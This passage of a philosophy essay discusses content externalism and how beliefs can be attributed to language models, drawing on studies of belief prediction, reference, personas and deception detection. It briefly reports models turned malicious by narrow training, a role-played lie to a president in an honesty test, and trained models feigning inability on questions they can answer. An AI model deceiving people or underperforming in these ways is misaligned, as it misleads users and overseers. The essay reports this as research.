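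The test shows that the surroundings matter to the action, but it does not show that the content of her belief matters. She believes that she owns the car in both cases, and the court's decision makes that belief false without changing what it is about. To test content separately, we would have to change what a belief is about while keeping the person's inner state and present surroundings the same. Oscar's journey to Twin Earth was such a case. His thoughts and his double's are about different liquids, but both men drink XYZ. The difference in content therefore affects only whether each man is right about what he is drinking and whether he gets the liquid he wanted.

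Moving a contestant's upbringing to the other community would change whether she wins Baker's quiz show, which may make it seem a better case for content. But the community also determines what "jade" means. A contestant who had no belief about the stone and guessed "jade" would win in the first community and lose in the second. So the prize depends on the meaning of the word she says, and the case does not show that the content of her belief makes any further difference.

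Beliefs can still be causes in the ordinary way. If someone tells Ann that her cup is empty, she will stop believing that there is tea in it, and she will not reach for it. Telling her this changes both her belief and her inner state, and we can allow both to change when we ask whether the belief was a cause. We keep her inner state fixed only to ask the narrower question of whether the part of a belief that replicas need not share makes a difference of its own. It makes no difference to her movements. Her surroundings often make a difference to her actions, but it is harder to find cases in which the content does so separately.

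### What evidence could settle

Stich and Perry can agree that Brutus's inner state moved his arm and that Caesar died because he was standing in the way, yet disagree about whether psychologists ought to explain the movement or the killing. No observation of the stabbing will settle this, but psychologists can compare how well each choice works. If the same generalisations about buying, selling and keeping promises hold for people who make very different movements, psychologists have a reason to study actions. If those generalisations keep failing and only ones about movements hold up, they have a reason to study movements, as Stich proposes. Either way, some psychologists could still study the other subject.

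Burge and Egan agree with Fodor that the surroundings affect behaviour only by affecting the body, so the fear of crazy mechanisms should not divide anyone. How often people correct their course during actions that take time is a real causal question. Researchers could close a road or change a sign and see whether drivers still reach their destinations. If most do, their intended destination predicts where they end up better than their first few movements do.

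In another example, which Fodor took from the philosopher Ned Block, a psychologist wants to know why some people prefer brisket to gruel. She would expect the causes to include their genes and what they ate as children. But if "brisket" means one cut of meat in Oscar's community and another in his double's, Burge's view implies that the two men have different preferences because their neighbours use the word differently. Fodor thought it mad to count the neighbours' use of a word among the causes of a food preference.

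McClamrock answers that the local use of a word might well help explain behaviour. Oscar may have learned that "brisket" is healthy, or that it impresses guests, without having a clear idea which cut it is. He will then buy whatever the local delicatessen sells under that name, so the way people use the word helps determine which meat he takes home. The label would make no difference in a blind tasting. McClamrock points out that people in blind tastings are as likely to choose a cheap beer as an expensive one, although they may choose differently in a shop. A psychologist could measure both kinds of preference and find out which better predicts what people eat. If preferences that depend on the label predict it better, she would have a practical reason to include the local use of a word in her explanation, even though that use affects Oscar's choice only through the label he reads.

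## Attributing beliefs to language models

Oscar and his double are imaginary, but anyone can make a pair of replicas by running two copies of a language model on the same text. A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting numbers called weights until it predicts the next token well. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. To produce a reply, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

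A language model's reply depends only on its weights, the text so far (the context), and chance in picking tokens. The weights stay the same during a conversation. Two copies with the same weights and context therefore go through the same internal states, apart from tiny rounding differences, even if one is answering a user in Toronto and the other a user in London.

People often say that a model "thinks" or "knows" something. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) warns that such words encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) holds that everyday practice gives some reason to attribute beliefs and knowledge to models, though evidence could override that reason. It urges more caution about attributing consciousness.

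Most theories of belief do not require consciousness, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *AI Wellbeing*. If aliens visited us, we could find out that they had beliefs without knowing whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel's account is an exception, since it would count a system without feelings as a borderline believer at most.

### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

If a model has a belief, an observer should be able to infer it from some of the model's answers and use it to predict others. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models, using 500 cases in each of three domains:

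- The model reads a patient's details from a US health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- The model reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to identify the werewolves, and judges whether a certain player is one.
- The model reads about a social science experiment and judges whether the average result was higher in condition A than in condition B.

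Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs for each case, using a different prompt for each. Three prompts asked how likely the thing in question was: as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as one of five ranges. Another asked for a simple decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 asked for decisions but stated the goal in one of three ways, at four levels each. At one of these levels, the instructions for the medical cases were equivalent to the following:

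| Framing | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20% |
| Costs | Missing a case is four times as costly as screening a healthy patient |
| Bet | Accepting the bet wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not |

Anyone who cares only about the average outcome should treat these three instructions alike. The bet breaks even at a probability of 20%, for example, because a 20% chance of winning 4 points balances an 80% chance of losing 1.

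Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number, *z*, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpret it as the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the patient is ill, that the player is a werewolf or that condition A had the higher result. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, their equation is:

logit Pr(*aⱼ* = 1 | *z*) = *αⱼ* + *βⱼ* logit(*z*)

Pr(*aⱼ* = 1 | *z*) is the probability that the model chooses "yes", and logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). *βⱼ* controls how sharply the choice depends on the belief, and *αⱼ* and *βⱼ* together set the threshold at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Suppose *βⱼ* is 2 and *αⱼ* is 2.77, which puts the threshold at 20%. The model will then recommend screening about 16% of the time when its degree of belief is 10%, and about 88% of the time when its degree of belief is 40%.

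In the equation, *βⱼ* must be positive so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without such restrictions, one number could encode any set of 16 answers, so a good fit would be uninformative.

After estimating *αⱼ* and *βⱼ* from one set of cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* in new cases from a model's three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions. They then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95 across the three domains, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers, or a more flexible curve, made almost no difference to the predictions.

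A harder test is to predict kinds of answers that played no part in fitting the equation. For this, Smolin and Wilder used the same *α* and *β* for all three framings and added the threshold *τⱼ* that each instruction implies:

logit Pr(*aⱼ* = 1 | *z*) = *α* + *β*[logit(*z*) − logit(*τⱼ*)]

They fitted this equation to two of the three framings and tested it on the third, did the same with the three domains, and then combined the two tests. For the most capable models, concordance was close to 1 and the predictions still accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation. Predictions for weaker models became much less accurate. An observer who had studied only a strong model's decisions about patients and experiments could therefore predict how it would bet on whether a player was a werewolf, given its other answers about that player.

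For the best models, the answer to a single request for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. The strongest models also switched from "no" to "yes" close to the threshold in their instructions. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion. They suggest that weaker models may also have degrees of belief, but ones that don't work like probabilities.

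Grzankowski and colleagues similarly warn against inferring from a single failure that a model lacks an ability. Models have often miscounted the r's in "strawberry", for example, because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as separate letters. People also make predictable mistakes in reasoning, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs.

When comparing strong and weak models, Smolin and Wilder left out every case in which a model failed to give all 16 answers in a readable form. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for one older model, Llama 3.1 70B, but almost none for the two GPT-5.6 models. The older model's score may therefore be better than it would have been on the full set.

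### Do models report what guides their choices?

A model's stated probability might have little to do with how it decides. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (February 2026). They used four medical diagnosis tasks and asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations.

They proposed two conditions. The first is that the stated probability should reflect all the information the model has about the patient's illness that affects its decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of being ill and recommends treating half of them. If that half turn out to be ill more often than the others, the model's recommendations reflect information that its stated probabilities left out.

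The second condition is that as the stated probability rises, the choices should shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. This condition is needed because a model that reported random numbers and chose at random would meet the first. Yamin and colleagues proved that both conditions hold for any agent that acts on its reported beliefs and comes close to maximising some goal, whatever that goal is.

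They found that the models' choices contained information missing from their reports, but that the gap was small for the strongest models. Yamin and colleagues, including Wilder, ask whether the stated probability could itself be the belief that guides the choices. Smolin and Wilder instead treat it as one imperfect measurement of a belief that the other answers also reveal, so a model can have a belief in their sense even if it reports that belief badly.

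### What a model's words refer to

Smolin and Wilder can call *z* a belief about kidney disease because English speakers understand their prompts to be about kidney disease. This doesn't settle whether the model's own words refer to kidneys, since a model trained only on text has had no direct contact with kidneys or patients.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that this lack of contact need not prevent a model's words from referring. In their example, Luke has never heard of the mathematician Peano until he reads a short article that wrongly credits Peano, rather than Gödel, with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though his only belief about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be saying anything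 about anyone.

Luke got the name "Peano" from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. A model trained on the article Luke read got the name from the same community. Critics object that a model has access only to the forms of words, and that form does not determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the words in the training text have a history that connects them to things, and that a speaker does not need to know this history. Putnam could refer to elms in the same way without being able to recognise one.

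Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber where his only contact with the world is a screen of text. If Izzy learned to converse normally, most people would accept that his word "Peano" referred to Peano. Whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers in the right way, which may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such an intention, and they do not claim to have proved that its words refer. They also leave open whether the model itself refers to anything by using its words.

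*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) accepts that reference depends on outside facts but argues that it also requires intentions, and that models lack them. Suppose Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Her statement is false because she meant the animal, even though everyone else can see that the object is the other kind of bat. Using a name to refer to the person others use it for also requires an intention. Kripke pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor.

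According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, nothing in a model could do what Sita's intention does. Training teaches it only to predict tokens, which often do not match the units of meaning in a language. The letters of "bat" also produce the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. Readers supply the meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the output, as they might with the ants' trail.

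The point about vectors is weaker than it looks, because each layer of the network updates a token's vector using information from earlier tokens (Beckmann and Butlin 2026, *Where is the Mind?*). The vector for "bat" can therefore differ between "the cricketer swung his bat" and "out of the cave flew a bat". This allows the network to treat the two uses differently, though it does not show that the model means anything by the word.

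Beckmann and Butlin also describe something like an intention. Anthropic's model Claude had to write a line that rhymed with one ending in "grab it". A pattern of activity representing "rabbit" appeared before Claude began the line and influenced the words leading up to "rabbit". However, this would be an intention to write a certain word, not to refer to rabbits, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept that Claude had it.

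Hattiangadi and Schoubye also give an argument close to Twin Earth. They imagine a community that produces exactly the same text as English speakers but means something very different by it. A model trained on that text would end up with the same weights, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning. They are arguing against Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who suggest that a model's outputs get their meaning from the training text, somewhat as a photocopy gets its meaning from the original, because the model is sensitive to whether text is intelligible. The argument may succeed against that view, but it does not show that the model's words have no reference. Swapping H2O for XYZ would not change Oscar's brain either, and on Putnam's account his word "water" still refers to whichever liquid his community uses it for.

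Some positions fall in between. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to the chains of communication through which people pass names on, but holds that its outputs can still have meaning and be true or false. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, start from internal states instead of words. They argue that language models meet key conditions of four kinds of philosophical theory about what makes a state represent something: carrying information about it, being an effect of it, sharing its structure, or having the function of indicating it. If they are right, a model's states could be about things without any intention to communicate, and might even supply the attitudes that Hattiangadi and Schoubye find missing.

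### Whose belief is it?

Suppose two users give a model the same patient's details. One conversation ends with the conclusion that the patient is probably ill, the other that the patient is probably well. If the believer is the model, it has contradicted itself, but if each conversation has its own believer, two believers disagree. Beckmann and Butlin discuss six candidates:

| Candidate | What it is | A difficulty |
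|---|---|---|
| Model | The network with its trained weights | Behaves very differently in different conversations |
| Physical instance | A piece of hardware running the model | Handles many conversations, and may handle only part of each |
| Virtual instance | The model at work in one conversation | Can change character halfway through |
| Thread | A whole conversation, even if the service switches models | The new model does not inherit the old one's internal states |
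| Instance-persona | The part of a conversation in which one persona is active | Begins with access to states formed under another persona |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms in a model that produce a persona in any conversation | Its conversations share no memory of one another |

Beckmann and Butlin report that Simon Goldstein and Lederman, whose approach is close to Dennett's, look for something whose behaviour they could predict from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires. No such set predicts everything a model does across its conversations, so they attribute beliefs to the model as it runs in a particular conversation. To predict its behaviour, they assume that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless and to achieve any goals in the prompt.

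Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, calls the things we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs", and identifies them with threads. Among other things, he wants them to last through a conversation and have coherent beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin object that a conversation contains a succession of minds if the service switches models partway through, because each new model receives only the transcript and has to process it from the beginning. For example, a model that took over from Claude after the words "His hunger" would not inherit Claude's plan to end the line with "rabbit", and might end it with "habit" instead.

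Personas also complicate attributing beliefs to language models. A persona, as Beckmann and Butlin use the term, is a stable character with recognisable beliefs, values and traits. Developers train models to adopt the persona of a helpful assistant, but training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. In some long conversations, a model drifts into a character that claims to be conscious.

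In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin gave the model Qwen 3 32B a conversation of this last kind. They then altered the internal results the model had stored while processing its earlier replies, but left the text unchanged. When they asked it ten times who it was, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered one called itself a "language model" every time. This is preliminary evidence that internal states, as well as the text, carry a persona through a conversation.

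What a model represents as true may also depend on the persona. Lampinen and colleagues, cited by Beckmann and Butlin, found that an internal signal distinguishing true claims from false ones varied with the persona. The question of what the model believes regardless of persona may then have no answer for some claims. However, Sturgeon and colleagues found that playing a historical figure such as Charles Darwin left a model's representations of truth largely unchanged. Beckmann and Butlin infer that many roles are shallower than personas.

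Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's belief varies between conversations about the same case. They had two models reason about 30 cases in each domain, five times per case, without stating a probability. After each piece of reasoning, they asked for the probability five times. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. For example, a model's answers might cluster around 20% after one piece of reasoning and around 40% after another.

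In a related test, they predicted a model's decisions from its reported probabilities, and its reported probabilities from its decisions. Predictions were usually better when the decision and the report followed the same piece of reasoning about a case, but answers that followed a different piece still helped. For prediction, it therefore makes sense to attribute some beliefs to the model and others to one conversation. This leaves open how many believers there are, since a person can also reach different conclusions by thinking about the same evidence on two occasions.

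### Role-play and deception

Researchers who study deception need to know what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have such examples.

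Deception can be hard to tell from habit. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may be trying to mislead its owner or may only have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether the dog changes its behaviour when its owner is plainly sceptical. Researchers can likewise vary a model's prompt, but they then have to know how each variation affects the model's beliefs.

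Role-play makes it hard to attribute beliefs to a language model. In one test of honesty, the model is asked to play a secret service agent who guards classified material under the White House and has a reason to hide a security breach from the US president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was safe, which is scored as dishonest. But its reply also described the agent snapping to attention, as a novel might. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher or an engineer. Gemini may have been writing fiction, in which case it was not lying when it wrote the agent's lie.

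In another experiment, the prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept identifying itself as Qwen under ordinary questioning, though strong contrary evidence could change its answer. A prompt to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. With the prompts from the honesty test, asking the model to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. Smith and colleagues think the first prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its answer was false but not deceptive.

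Smith and colleagues take a view of belief like Dennett's, on which we infer what an agent believes from what it does and wants. We know roughly what animals want, but much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. Its beliefs also change with context far more easily than an animal's. And in a conversation, a model can contradict what it has said only by saying something else, whereas a person's actions may reveal a lie. Smith and colleagues suggest that models that use tools and act on their surroundings may provide better evidence of what they believe.

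Smolin and Wilder's method does not remove these problems. Their models' "decisions" were also words, since nobody screened a patient as a result. A model that consistently pretended to think a patient was healthy might give 16 answers that all fitted the same low value of *z*, and the method would then recover the pretended belief.

### What predictive success would show

On Dennett's view, results like Smolin and Wilder's are close to what it is to have beliefs. He required a real pattern to have a shorter description, and here one number and a simple rule replace 16 answers. The rule also still works when the question changes. But the pattern covers much less than a person's belief does. Someone who believes that a friend has kidney disease will worry and ask about treatment, among other things, while the experiment covered only isolated judgements and choices. Meeting McCarthy's condition,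 that an ascription should give the same information about a machine as about a person, would therefore require more evidence.

Fodor would ask what produced the pattern. Suppose 16 doctors, all good at judging the risk of kidney disease, each answered one of the prompts. Their answers would agree closely because each would depend on the patient's actual risk. A single number would predict them all, but no single belief would have produced them. The branching experiment does not rule out that a model's answers likewise have separate sources, since doctors who had read the same notes would also tend to change their answers together. To find out whether a model's answers come from one internal state, researchers have to examine the model's internal workings.

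Stich could accept every prediction and deny that content helped to produce them. The equations would work equally well for the community that produces the same text but means something else by it, because that community's model would have the same weights. The equations would also work if *z* were just a label for an internal state that tends to produce certain words. Stich could give the predictions more weight under his later position, which leaves open whether a successful science can use the category of belief.

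The second equation makes the choice depend on a degree of belief and an instructed goal, and its predictions succeed in new domains, whether the choice concerns patients, werewolves or experiments. It therefore resembles the general law Perry could rely on, that agents tend to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true. But the equation predicts which words a model will produce, and Perry would also want to explain what the model achieves by producing them, which depends on the model's circumstances.

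### When training and use happen in different circumstances

None of these studies applies Perry's compensation condition to language models, so what follows is an inference from the condition itself. The condition holds if a true belief leads to a result that satisfies the agent's desire. A model's internal state comes from its weights and context, and its closest equivalent to a bodily movement is the text it produces.

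Suppose that clinics in Toronto and London each give a copy of the same model a patient's details, and that the two sets of details happen to be identical. Both copies recommend screening "this patient". Each recommendation is about the patient whose details are in that copy's prompt, and each clinic screens its own patient. As with Ann's cup, the circumstances that determine what the belief is about also determine who benefits. If a clinic's software attached the answer to somebody else's file, the clinic would screen someone other than the patient the belief is about.

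Training is different because it happens before the model is used and in a different setting. Suppose a model learned from a manual that a command lists old files, but a newer version of the software uses that command to delete them. When a user asks to see the old files, the model runs the command and deletes them. If the model's belief is about the version in the manual, it is true but still leads to an unwanted result, so the compensation condition fails. If the belief is about the version on the user's computer, it is false and the condition does not apply. It is hard to decide which version the belief is about, because the belief may contain nothing that stands for a version. Perry's example of the Z-lander who is carried abroad asleep raises the same difficulty. A model without access to today's date is in a similar position to Stich's frozen man.

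Putting the missing facts in the prompt often solves the problem. Smith and colleagues give the example of a programmer who says that Gemini is confused because it thinks a project uses one software tool when the project uses another. The programmer then names the right tool in the prompt. This ordinary explanation by false belief identifies both the error and how to correct it.

Training can also produce a belief that has little to do with the model's own circumstances. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on a few hundred brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. In one version, the reactions were those of someone who believes they are incapable. These models sometimes said "I don't know" to factual questions that they had answered correctly. They did this roughly three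 to six times as often as models trained on the reactions of someone who feels capable. The effect lasted when the researchers gave a model a different role.

Wu and colleagues trained ten models on each of six beliefs about the self, three negative and three positive, and had them choose between replies expressing all six. When a model chose a reply of the same kind as its training, negative or positive, it picked the belief it had been trained on about half the time, compared with a third by chance, so general gloominess does not fully explain the change. If the models trained to feel incapable really believe that they cannot answer the questions, they are wrong, and their mistake comes from somebody's reaction to a bus rather than from their own record. Compensation does not apply to a false belief, but attributing one helps explain why these models fail at something they can do.

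It is harder to say what a model wants. If we assumed that it wanted whatever its output brought about, the condition would hold trivially. Smolin and Wilder avoided a similar problem by stating the goal in the prompt. Researchers could do the same with models that carry out tasks, and change some facts about the surroundings after training. They could then compare how often a model achieves the goal when the prompt includes the new facts and when the model has to rely on what it learned in training.
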